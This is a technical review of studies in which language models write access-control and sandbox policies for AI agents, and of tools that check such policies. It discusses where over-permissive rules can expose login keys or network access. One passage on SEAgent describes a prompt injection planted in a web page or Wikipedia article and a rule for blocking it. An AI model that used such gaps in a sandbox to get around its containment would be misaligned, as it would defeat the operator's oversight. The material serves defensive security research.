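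A policy counted as fully correct if it compiled, passed a style check, allowed a request it should allow and refused one it should refuse. The proposed method produced a fully correct policy for 50.3% of the rules, and the single prompt did so for 15.3%. Most of the gap arose because the single prompt produced a policy for only 77 rules. On those 77, the results were much closer, at 90.9% for the proposed method and 74.0% for the single prompt. If a system refuses requests by default, a missing policy is also a fairly safe failure, because access stays blocked.

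The most worrying results concern rules that deny something or carry a condition:

| Error | Single prompt | Proposed method |
|---|---|---|
| No active deny rule | 5 of 8 (62.5%) | 1 of 8 (12.5%) |
| Missing ownership condition | 3 of 5 (60%) | 0 of 5 |
| Missing status condition | 4 of 9 (44%) | 0 of 9 |

The percentages are based on very few policies. Five errors in eight are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 24% to 91%. The proposed method's perfect scores for ownership and status are also weaker evidence than they seem, because its two extra checks look for the same conditions that the researchers then counted. It has no check for other limits, such as "during business hours".

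The request tests can also hide errors, because the method adjusts them to fit the policy. If a request that the policy should refuse meets all its conditions, the method changes the request until it breaks one. This repairs badly written tests, but it could also discard a good one. Suppose a rule allows access only during business hours and the model leaves the time limit out of the policy. A test request sent at midnight would meet all the remaining conditions, so the method could replace it with a request from someone in the wrong role. The policy would refuse that request and pass the test, even though the time limit is missing. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy acknowledge that their tests measure whether a policy is usable, not whether it fully matches the intention, and they plan to separate the writing of tests from the writing of policies.

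Refusal tests are easy to pass because a policy that refuses everything passes all of them. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy's *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026) describes a similar system whose policies passed 98.9% of the refusal tests but only 82.2% of the tests where access should be granted.

### When a missing deny rule matters

The 62.5% figure counts a missing deny rule as an error even when the policy denies the action by default, so it does not show that Claude's policies allow forbidden actions more than half the time. For the rule "nurses may not change prescriptions", a policy that contains only `default allow := false` counts as an error, but an application that checks `allow` would still reject a nurse's change. All 77 single-prompt policies had the correct default.

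A missing deny rule is dangerous when another rule grants the access. If the hospital also has a rule that all staff may change prescriptions, and nurses are staff, only a deny rule or a narrower permission will stop nurses from changing them. Even a deny rule may not be enough in Rego, which attaches no special meaning to the names "allow" and "deny". The policy or the application has to specify which takes precedence. In Cedar, a matching "forbid" rule always overrides any "permit" rule.

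The omission also matters because some programs check only for a `deny` result and proceed if there isn't one. In those programs, an otherwise empty policy would permit everything.

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy checked whether an active deny rule was present but did not separate these situations, and they tested each English rule on its own. Some of the five errors may therefore have been harmless until someone combined the policy with others. The ownership and status errors are stronger evidence of over-permissive policies, because a permission without its condition grants too much access by itself.

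The same distinction applies to sandboxes. An AppArmor profile is an allowlist, so if a model writing one omits a rule denying access to the login keys, the keys stay protected unless another rule is too broad. Claude Code's sandbox allows most reading by default, so the same omission would by itself expose the keys.

### Policies drawn from an application's code

Developers often have no written list of rules to give a model. *Reparo* (Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had models work out the intended rules for 228 public GitHub projects from their code, comments and documentation. Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the policies without seeing the developers' own. When a validator found an error, the model received the error message and tried again.

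After these repairs, nearly all the policies were valid. Different models, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.2, wrote test requests with expected decisions, and the policies' agreement with them varied by language:

| Language | Projects | Valid after repair | Agreement with tests | Tests involving six or more conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFGA | 75 | 100% | 98.2–99.6% | Under 3% |
| Cedar | 53 | 99.1–100% | 82.0–86.5% | 36.6% |
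| Rego | 100 | 99.0–100% | 76.3–80.2% | 35.8% |

Mostofa and colleagues attribute the differences to the number of conditions behind each decision. Most OpenFGA decisions depended on at most one relationship, while more than a third of those in Cedar and Rego depended on at least six conditions. This fits the idea that models make more mistakes in languages that let them draw more distinctions. But the projects differed by language, and people may choose Rego when their requirements are already complicated. A fair comparison would give the models the same requirements in all three languages.

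A policy language that is not expressive enough can also make a policy over-permissive. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) describes loading model-written policies into the Policy Machine, an access-control program from the US standards institute NIST. The program accepted every statement, but it cannot check conditions, so in the basic version of the translation, permissions meant to apply only under some condition applied all the time. This affected 98 of 715 permissions (13.7%), and a better model would not have prevented it.

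A smaller test in *Reparo* shows most clearly that validity reveals little about correctness. With all the evidence from 12 Cedar projects, DeepSeek wrote policies that agreed with 91.9% of the expected decisions. Without the documentation, 40 of the 41 rules it wrote were still valid, but agreement fell to 47.7%, about the same as a coin toss, mainly because the model left out rules. Cedar refuses anything that no rule permits, so many of these errors probably denied people access they should have had.

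Developers' own policies were invalid more often, with 40.6% to 55.7% failing their language's validator. An invalid policy is not necessarily unsafe. One widely used monitoring project failed only because its policy files lacked a small configuration file, and adding it fixed the problem. Among 20 Cedar projects whose own policies were completely valid, the models' policies made the same decision as the developers' on 83.9% to 86.5% of requests. Neither set of policies is known to be correct, so this comparison doesn't show which made more mistakes.

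### Errors in the tests

The agreement rates are only as reliable as the tests, which GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.2 wrote from the same code, comments and documentation that the policy writers used. Each test contained a request, the data needed to run it, the expected decision and the lines of evidence behind that decision. Where possible, the models wrote pairs of requests that differed in one condition, so that one should be allowed and the other refused.

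When a policy disagreed with a test, the test-writing model rechecked the evidence and corrected the test if it had misread something. It did not recheck tests that ran and agreed with the policy, so the procedure removed mistakes that lowered the agreement rate but not those that raised it.

Two people then reviewed a random sample of 130 tests for each language. They judged 96.9% of the OpenFGA tests, 93.1% of the Cedar tests and 91.5% of the Rego tests to be correct. The effect of the faulty tests depends on whether the policies contain the same mistakes. Suppose that a policy gets a fraction p of its decisions wrong, that a fraction t of the expected decisions are wrong, and that the two kinds of error are independent. Then

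agreement = (1 − p)(1 − t) + pt

The last term covers cases where the policy and the test are both wrong and therefore match. For Rego, an agreement rate of 78% with t = 8.5% gives p ≈ 16%. The policies would then be right about 84% of the time, so the faulty tests would make them look less accurate than they are.

The errors may not be independent, however. If 3.1% of the OpenFGA tests expected the wrong decision, independent errors would limit agreement to 96.9%, but measured agreement was 99.6%. The gap could be due to chance, because the reviewers checked only 130 tests, or to tests they rejected for reasons other than a wrong decision, such as missing information. The policies and tests could also have shared mistakes. If a misleading comment led both models to the same wrong decision, the policies would look better than they are. Mostofa and colleagues used models from different companies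 to reduce this risk, but they concede that agreement alone does not prove correctness.

The developers of a photo-sharing application had written a rule that let one named user view an album. The models could not see that name, and a generated policy let any signed-in user view the album. The generated policies passed all 16 tests. Mostofa and colleagues consider the broader rule a sensible generalisation, and the album's name, DoePublicPhotos, supports that reading. But if the developers meant exactly what they wrote, the new policy is over-permissive and the tests missed it.

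Tests from a single model also exercised only 53.0% to 65.8% of the conditions in the Rego policies, so a third or more could have been wrong without affecting the result. Measuring agreement also gives wrong refusals and wrong permissions equal weight, although an attacker can exploit only wrong permissions.

*AutoCedar* (2026) compared model-written Cedar policies with reference policies in 200 cases. Policies that the model wrote directly were equivalent to the reference in 66.0% of cases. This rose to 89.0% with a system that first turned the requirements into a formal target for people to review, then had the model correct its policy against that target.

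Asking a model to explain a finished policy is a weaker check. According to *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025), models can explain a policy consistently and still fail to rebuild an equivalent one. A developer who reads a convincing summary may therefore miss a small difference that grants too much access.

Using a project's own files as evidence carries an additional risk for agents. In a bookstore application that Mostofa and colleagues examined, an exception that let one publisher view another's book came from a code comment. An agent often works with files strangers have edited, so a policy based on comments could let an attacker influence what the agent may do.

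### Tests closer to agent sandboxes

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing a real agent sandbox. It confines the MCP servers that give agents extra tools. Each server gets a manifest that lists the capabilities it needs, such as reading files or connecting to the network, and a container blocks everything else. GPT-5-mini wrote five drafts of each manifest from the server's code, and GPT-5 combined them.

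The researchers sent 96 manifests to the servers' developers and report that 80.9% were correct. That percentage is based on only 21 manifests, of which developers accepted 17 and rejected four. 71 developers never replied, and four cases were still under discussion. One developer pointed out that the model had requested permission to read files for a server that did not need it.

The researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers, and the models produced identical ones for 28. In the other 20, the researchers counted 23 missing capabilities and six unnecessary ones, which suggests that the models erred mostly towards blocking too much. However, they report that 94% of the capabilities the models listed were correct and that the models included 96% of those needed. If these rates came from the same pooled counts, they would imply more unnecessary capabilities than missing ones, so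 the direction of the errors is uncertain.

The task was also simpler than writing a full sandbox policy, because the models chose from fewer than 20 capabilities, much like the model that labelled tools in Yan's study, and left the details to the user. In the running example, a manifest could correctly list file reading and network access, but the developer would still have to exclude the login keys and name the package registry.

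*ActPlane* (2026) has an agent write detailed rules for an operating system to enforce on other agents. The agent translated 607 plain-language policies into 1,283 lines of rules in 34 minutes. The main test was whether the rules would compile. Two models then cross-checked all the rules for correctness, and people reviewed a random 100 of the policies. About two-thirds of the rules' clauses only send a notification, so mistakes in them would affect the notifications people receive but not what an agent can do.

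Researchers have used models to write test programs rather than seccomp filters, then traced those programs to build the filters. Two such projects, both presented as posters, examined some of the same server programs, though neither tested agents. *Hybrid Seccomp Profiling with LLM Assistance for Container Security* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) recorded 93 system calls for the database PostgreSQL, while the filter in *AI-assisted sandboxing container policy generation* (Vo and Liljestrand, 2026) allowed 155. For Memcached, which stores temporary data, the counts were 48 and 63. Different software versions or start-up steps could explain part of the gap, but it resembles the disagreement among the seven developers who wrote filters by hand. Vo and Liljestrand's filters blocked 24 of 25 attack patterns for PostgreSQL and all 20 for Memcached.

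Sha, Liu and colleagues (2024) had a language model write AppArmor profiles from program analysis and logs in *Automatic generation of AppArmor security policies based on large language models*. They report that the profiles were complete and concise and did not interfere with normal use, though an over-permissive profile would not interfere either.

Policies that track where an agent's data may go have been checked even less. In *Environment Steering* (2026), researchers corrected a model's policies for ten tasks by hand, then used some as examples for the rest. They warn that the policies, which they assessed only by rough methods, may be too permissive or missing.

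No 2026 study appears to have measured how often models make mistakes when they write SELinux rules, AppArmor profiles, seccomp filters or coding agents' settings files. Settings files would be the easiest to test, since many developers could ask their agent to write one. A syntax check would not catch a missing slash, as in `Read(/home/dev/.ssh/**)`, so the tester would need to have the agent try to open a file in the real key folder.

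## Simpler policy languages and automatic checks

Designers of sandbox policy languages can help prevent mistakes by giving users fewer choices, and users, whether people or models, can run automatic checks on the policies they write. Three systems from 2026 change what users have to write, but their designers do not report testing any of them with people writing policies.

### Rules attached to protected resources

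SELinux and AppArmor policies start from a program and list what it may use. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *USEC*, describe a mandatory access control system that starts from a resource and lists who may use it. For the running example, a policy modelled on the paper's camera example would look roughly like this:

```json
{ "name": "login-keys", "type": "object", "subtype": "file",
  "attrs": { "path": "/home/dev/.ssh" },
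  "available_operations": ["read", "readwrite", "deny"] }

{ "policies": [{
    "subject": { "name": "ssh" },
    "objects": [{ "object": "login-keys", "operations": ["read"] }]
}] }
```

The first block declares the login keys as a protected resource, and the second lets the SSH program read them. USEC blocks every other program, including the agent, from accessing the keys. The developer does not have to list everything else the agent does.

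If no rule mentions a resource, USEC falls back on ordinary file permissions. The set of protected resources therefore works like a denylist, and any file the developer forgets stays open to the agent. Jiang and colleagues say that USEC does not check for missing resources and that whoever deploys it must declare them all. They wanted to avoid breaking legitimate programs, a problem that leads many companies to turn SELinux off.

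The researchers wrote USEC and SELinux policies to stop third-party apps from using a computer's camera. The USEC policy took fewer than 20 lines, and the SELinux policy took more than 300. On UOS, a version of Linux, the full USEC policy has 11 modules and the SELinux policy has 320, but the difference in file size is much smaller (949 KB against 2.1 MB). The camera test is the fairer comparison because SELinux covers the whole system, while USEC covers only declared resources. Even in that test, as with Google's shortened SELinux policy, the shorter policy is not necessarily stricter.

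USEC slowed a web server by 4.3%, compared with 12.0% for SELinux and 15.1% for AppArmor. The difference matters because operators often disable protection that slows busy systems. More than 210 security vendors have adopted USEC, and it was running on more than 8 million machines by early 2025. Three of the paper's authors work for UnionTech, the company behind UOS. The adoption figures show that companies can tolerate USEC, but not that their policies protect everything they should.

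### Rules that tighten during a task

With Sandlock, the developer lists the folders the agent may read or write and the hosts it may contact. Sandlock blocks everything else, so the developer needs no rule to protect the login keys. Its network rules do not accept wildcard host names, which prevents one common way of widening a policy after a failed installation. A rule that names only a port still allows any host on that port.

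The program running the agent can also supply a function that Sandlock calls when the agent does certain things, such as starting a program. In the running example, it could cut off the network once the tests begin:

```python
def on_event(event, ctx):
    if event.syscall == "execve" and event.argv_contains("pytest"):
        ctx.restrict_network([])
    return 0
```

When the agent starts `pytest`, a common test program, this function replaces the list of allowed hosts with an empty one for the rest of the run. The last line lets the program start.

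Such a function is easy to get wrong. If the project later switches test programs, the condition never matches and the registry stays reachable. The tests still pass, so the developer sees no sign of the problem. Wang and Zheng warn that hostile code can also rename a program, so they treat the command name as a hint that a new stage has begun and rely on the kernel-enforced rules for containment.

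The order of the lines matters too. In the paper's sample function, a command containing the name of a download tool reaches a `return` line before the lines that cut off the network, so it starts with the network open unless an earlier command has already closed it. This may be deliberate, but a reviewer has to trace the code to notice it.

Sandlock can also split a task into stages with separate policies, so that one stage reads private data without network access and another uses the network without being able to read that data. It enforces the split the policy author specifies but cannot check whether that split is safe.

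Wang and Zheng ran ten checks of Sandlock's enforcement, such as reading inside and outside the permitted folders, and all gave the right result. Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to each command's startup time, a delay that matters for agents that run dozens of short commands a minute. The researchers wrote the policies themselves, so the checks do not show how often other developers would make mistakes when writing their own.

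### Labels on an agent's tools

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, which applies mandatory access control to an agent's tool calls. SEAgent checks each call before it runs, so it is closer to permission rules than to a sandbox around a process.

The author first gives each tool five labels. They describe what the tool acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, whether the results contain personal data and whether the results can be trusted. The author then writes rules about how information may flow between tools. A shortened version of one rule from the paper looks like this:

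```
Goal deny
Path tool:$A -> * -> tool:$B
Rule A.integrity=="UNFILTERED" AND B.action=="WRITE"
     AND B.sensitivity=="HIGH"
```

This rule blocks a highly sensitive write if the agent has already received unchecked text from another tool. For example, it would apply if the agent read a web page containing a prompt injection and then tried to change an important record. The policy author can add a tool by labelling it, without writing another rule.

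With four such rules, no attack succeeded in two sets of simulated attacks, including one in which 39.1% succeeded against an unprotected agent. In a separate test, SEAgent blocked only two legitimate tasks, both after the agent had looked something up on Wikipedia. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling the Wikipedia tool as trusted in a real deployment. That would prevent these blocks but also remove the rule's protection if someone planted instructions in an article.

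The attack results assume correct labels. SEAgent allows any call that matches no rule, so a wrong label can leave a tool unprotected. A language model and human annotators independently labeled 80 tools, and the researchers measured their agreement using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was lowest for sensitivity, at 0.77. For example, the model rated a web-browsing tool as low sensitivity, but the annotators rated it as moderate. The full version of the rule above covers moderate and high sensitivity, so the model's label would exempt that tool.

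Small mistakes in the rules could have the same effect. The paper's policies use both "integrity" and "integrality" for the same label, though its formal grammar contains only "integrity". This is probably a typo, since the experiments worked. But if a program treated a misspelt condition as false instead of reporting an error, a rule meant to block an attack would never apply.

### What a coarse language cannot express

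The simplest policy language for the running example might have three switches, for reading files, writing files and using the network. It allows only 2³ = 8 policies, so a developer could quickly understand them all. But none of them is right, because the agent needs all three abilities to fix the bug, and turning them all on exposes the login keys and lets the agent contact any host.

According to Rashidi, a review of 13 agent frameworks found that users often had to choose between unrestricted file access and constant approval requests.

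| Language | Can the agent read the login keys? | Network access during the tests | What a reviewer has to understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three switches | Yes | Any host | Three settings |
| USEC | No, if the developer declares them | Any undeclared host | Which resources are missing |
| Sandlock's fixed rules | No | The registry | Lists of folders and hosts |
| Sandlock with a function | No | None, if the function works | The lists, the code and the order of events |

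For this task, Sandlock's fixed rules seem the best compromise. They protect the keys, and the one excess permission, registry access during the tests, is fairly minor. A function would be worth the extra review if the registry accepted uploads, because a malicious test could then send data out through the registry.

When a policy is too coarse, developers may add a second mechanism to get around it. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) describes a setup in which the sandbox blocks traffic that the agent legitimately needs. If a separate guard approves a request, the software running the agent makes the request outside the sandbox. This lets the agent do its work, but a reviewer can no longer tell from the sandbox policy alone what the agent can reach.

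Finer distinctions can also make a policy safer without blocking useful work. In *ClawLess* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an agent can be allowed to use a password or key without being able to read it. The system can also wait to close outgoing connections until the agent has read a sensitive file, whereas a fixed policy would have to forbid either the reading or the connections from the start. But the reviewer then has to consider what the agent did earlier, because that determines whether a connection is allowed.

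Some languages deliberately leave out this kind of memory. According to *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), Cedar is "stateless by design", which suits single requests but limits rules that depend on the order of an agent's actions. NVIDIA says its OpenShell sandbox uses a single policy file to control Landlock, seccomp and a network proxy. The file rules are locked when the sandbox starts, but the network rules can change while it runs. In the running example, the keys would stay blocked, and the developer could still block network access before the tests.

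### Checking the text of a policy

A check can compensate for some of a language's complexity. To help Android device makers find mistakes in their SELinux rules, Reshetova, Bonazzi and Asokan (2016), in *SELint*, built a tool with five checks:

- Two checks find long groups of permissions or rules that standard macros could replace, which makes the policy easier to read.
- One check scores rules by how risky they look, or by whether they cross between trusted and untrusted parts of the system.
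- One check looks for rules that do nothing without other rules, and for debugging rules that should not reach customers.
- One check reports any access that an expert has forbidden, much like Google's neverallow rules, but without making it part of the policy's build.

The risk score for an ordinary allow rule is

score = (domain risk + type risk) / 60 × permission weight

Domains and types each score up to 30, and permission weights go up to 1. For a rule that lets an untrusted program read a security file, the default values give a score of (30 + 30) / 60 × 0.9 = 0.9. An expert might review this rule before one that scores 0.3.

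The expert also chooses the values, so the score mostly reflects what the expert already considers important. If a developer created a new label for login keys and the tool gave it a value of zero, the same rule would score only 0.45. Reshetova and colleagues warn that a rule can score high without being dangerous or low without being safe.

Three SELinux experts from different companies tried the tool and found it valuable, and one used it to identify domains with too many privileges. All three had responded to a mailing-list announcement, so they may have been unusually interested in such tools. On a policy that expanded into about 3.1 million rules, four of the five checks took 20 seconds or less, and the fifth, the search for larger macros, took almost 54 minutes. The researchers did not measure whether the tool reduced errors in finished policies.

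*Policy*, from the agent framework OpenClaw, describes a command that compares an agent's settings with a written list of requirements and reports any differences, but does not block actions while the agent runs. According to OpenClaw's *CLI commands*, if the tool cannot read the record of approved commands, it reports that the evidence is missing instead of giving a pass. This is sensible, because a missing file would otherwise pass the check.

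### Testing permitted and forbidden actions

A developer can also test a policy by trying things inside the sandbox. Suppose that the policy for the running example lets the agent read the whole home folder, write in the project folder and contact any host. A short test might give these results:

| Action | Intended result | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a source file in the project | Succeeds | Succeeds |
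| Run the project's tests | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Download a library from the registry | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Read a file in the login-key folder | Fails | **Succeeds** |
| Contact a host other than the registry | Fails | **Succeeds** |
| Change a file outside the project | Fails | Fails |

Ordinary use would cover only the first three rows, so the policy would look correct. The fourth and fifth rows show that it allows too much. The developer then blocks the key folder and allows only the registry, and all six actions give the intended result.

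But the agent can still read the rest of the home folder. If that folder contains a password file for a cloud service, and the developer did not think to include it in the test, the test will not reveal the problem, because a check of forbidden actions covers only the actions its author listed. Denying access to the whole home folder and then allowing the project would be safer, since it would also protect files the developer had forgotten.

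An action can also fail for reasons unrelated to the policy. If the test looks for a key file that does not exist, the attempt fails whether or not the policy blocks it. The developer should first confirm that the same action works outside the sandbox, preferably using a dummy file in the real key folder. The developer should also test both the agent's built-in tools and shell commands, because they may follow different rules. The log may also be misleading. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* notes that a refusal labelled as coming from the sandbox does not always mean that the sandbox blocked an access attempt.

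Tests run in the real sandbox can also expose bugs in its implementation. A developer who tried to contact a host while Claude Code's domain list was empty would have found that bug.

*OpenAgentFlow* (2026) describes a system for controlling groups of agents and uses a similar pair of tests. The system should block 50 writes of sensitive data and allow 50 harmless cases. Half of the harmless cases contain values that only look sensitive, so a policy that blocks too much will fail. In a separate set of tests, the system allows actions involving unlisted targets until someone adds a rule, after which it should block them. These tests show that new rules take effect, but also that actions on a target stay allowed if someone forgets to add a rule for it.

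Perfect enforcement does not help if the policy is wrong. *KedgeFlow* (2026) describes a system that controls what agents in a company may do. When the system was deliberately given a policy that was too permissive, an unwanted action received valid authorisation and went through.

### Comparing policies with a solver

Developers can avoid some of the work of listing forbidden actions by comparing a new policy with an old one. For Cedar, an automatic solver can check whether

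allowed(new) ⊆ allowed(old)

The solver can check whether the old policy already allows every request that the new one allows. As *AutoCedar* explains, this check covers all possible requests within the supported part of the language, while tests cover only a finite list.

Suppose the developer in the running example replaces the registry with a wildcard after a failed installation. A solver that could read the sandbox's policy language would compare the two policies and report that the new one allows hosts the old one refused. The developer would not need to predict which host an attacker might use. But if the old policy already let the agent read the login keys, the comparison would not report that access, because it had not changed.

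OpenShell has a tool closer to this use. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell*, the tool either proves that a policy's permissions stay within a boundary the operator has set or gives an example of an action that exceeds it. An example such as "the agent can send data to this host" would probably help a reviewer more than a list of changed lines, but NVIDIA's description includes no measurements of the tool's effect on errors. The check also depends on the operator setting the right boundary.

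Other checks look for contradictions within a policy. Lu and colleagues use a solver to confirm that a downloaded script never has more permissions than the agent that runs it, and that the agent never has more than the software monitoring it. This catches a policy that blocks the agent from reading the login keys but lets its scripts read them. It would not catch a policy that let the script, the agent and the monitoring software all read the keys.

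Making rules easier for a solver to process can make them harder for people to read. To keep the comparison simple, Lu and colleagues replaced the usual permission to execute a file with one called "NoExecute". More trusted parts of the system have more permissions, including this one, so giving the agent an extra "permission" can stop it from running a file. A developer could easily misread that as allowing the agent to run it.

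A proof also covers only the mathematical model of a policy. *FAVA* (2026), which describes a system for authorising agents' actions, states that its guarantee does not cover the step that extracts rules from ordinary language. If that step misses the word "not", the solver can correctly prove that the system enforces the wrong rule. A proof about OpenShell's modelled permissions would not reveal a fault in the software that enforces them, so developers still need to test the real sandbox.

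The clearest measured benefit is the rise in correct policies in the *AutoCedar* experiment. The system locked the reviewed target before the model wrote the policy, so the model could not change the target to match its mistakes. The benefit could be smaller for sandbox policies if their effects are harder to model.

### Moving complexity into the translator

The main objection to simple policy languages is that they only move the complexity elsewhere. Software still has to translate a short rule into detailed kernel rules, and the developer has to trust that software. In OpenBSD's Pledge, for example, a single word can stand for dozens of system calls.

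USEC's short policies depend on 82,412 lines of new code. Part of that code translates a permission, such as reading a file, into the points in the kernel where USEC must check for it. Jiang and colleagues first thought one translation table would work everywhere, but found that the right checks varied between kernel versions and products. People now maintain the table by hand, and if they leave out a check, a correct policy may not protect the resource.

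The translator may also add rules that the person writing the policy doesn't see. USEC can generate rules for an app from little more than its name. The template for those rules contains a line called `deepin_access_all_sensitive_resource`, which the paper does not explain. The line's name suggests a very broad permission, although other rules may narrow it. An administrator who supplied only the app's name would have no reason to check the template.

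However, specialists can fix a translator once for everyone, as they could have done with FBAC-LSM's faulty web-browser functionality. If 1,000 developers wrote their own detailed rules and 5% made a dangerous mistake, about 50 policies would be unsafe, and each of those developers would have to find and fix their own mistake. A single fault in a shared translator could expose all 1,000 policies, but one update could also fix them.

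A shared translator is therefore safer only if specialists test it thoroughly and its users install updates quickly. USEC refuses to compile a policy if the translation table does not match the kernel version, so the developer gets an error instead of a policy with missing checks.
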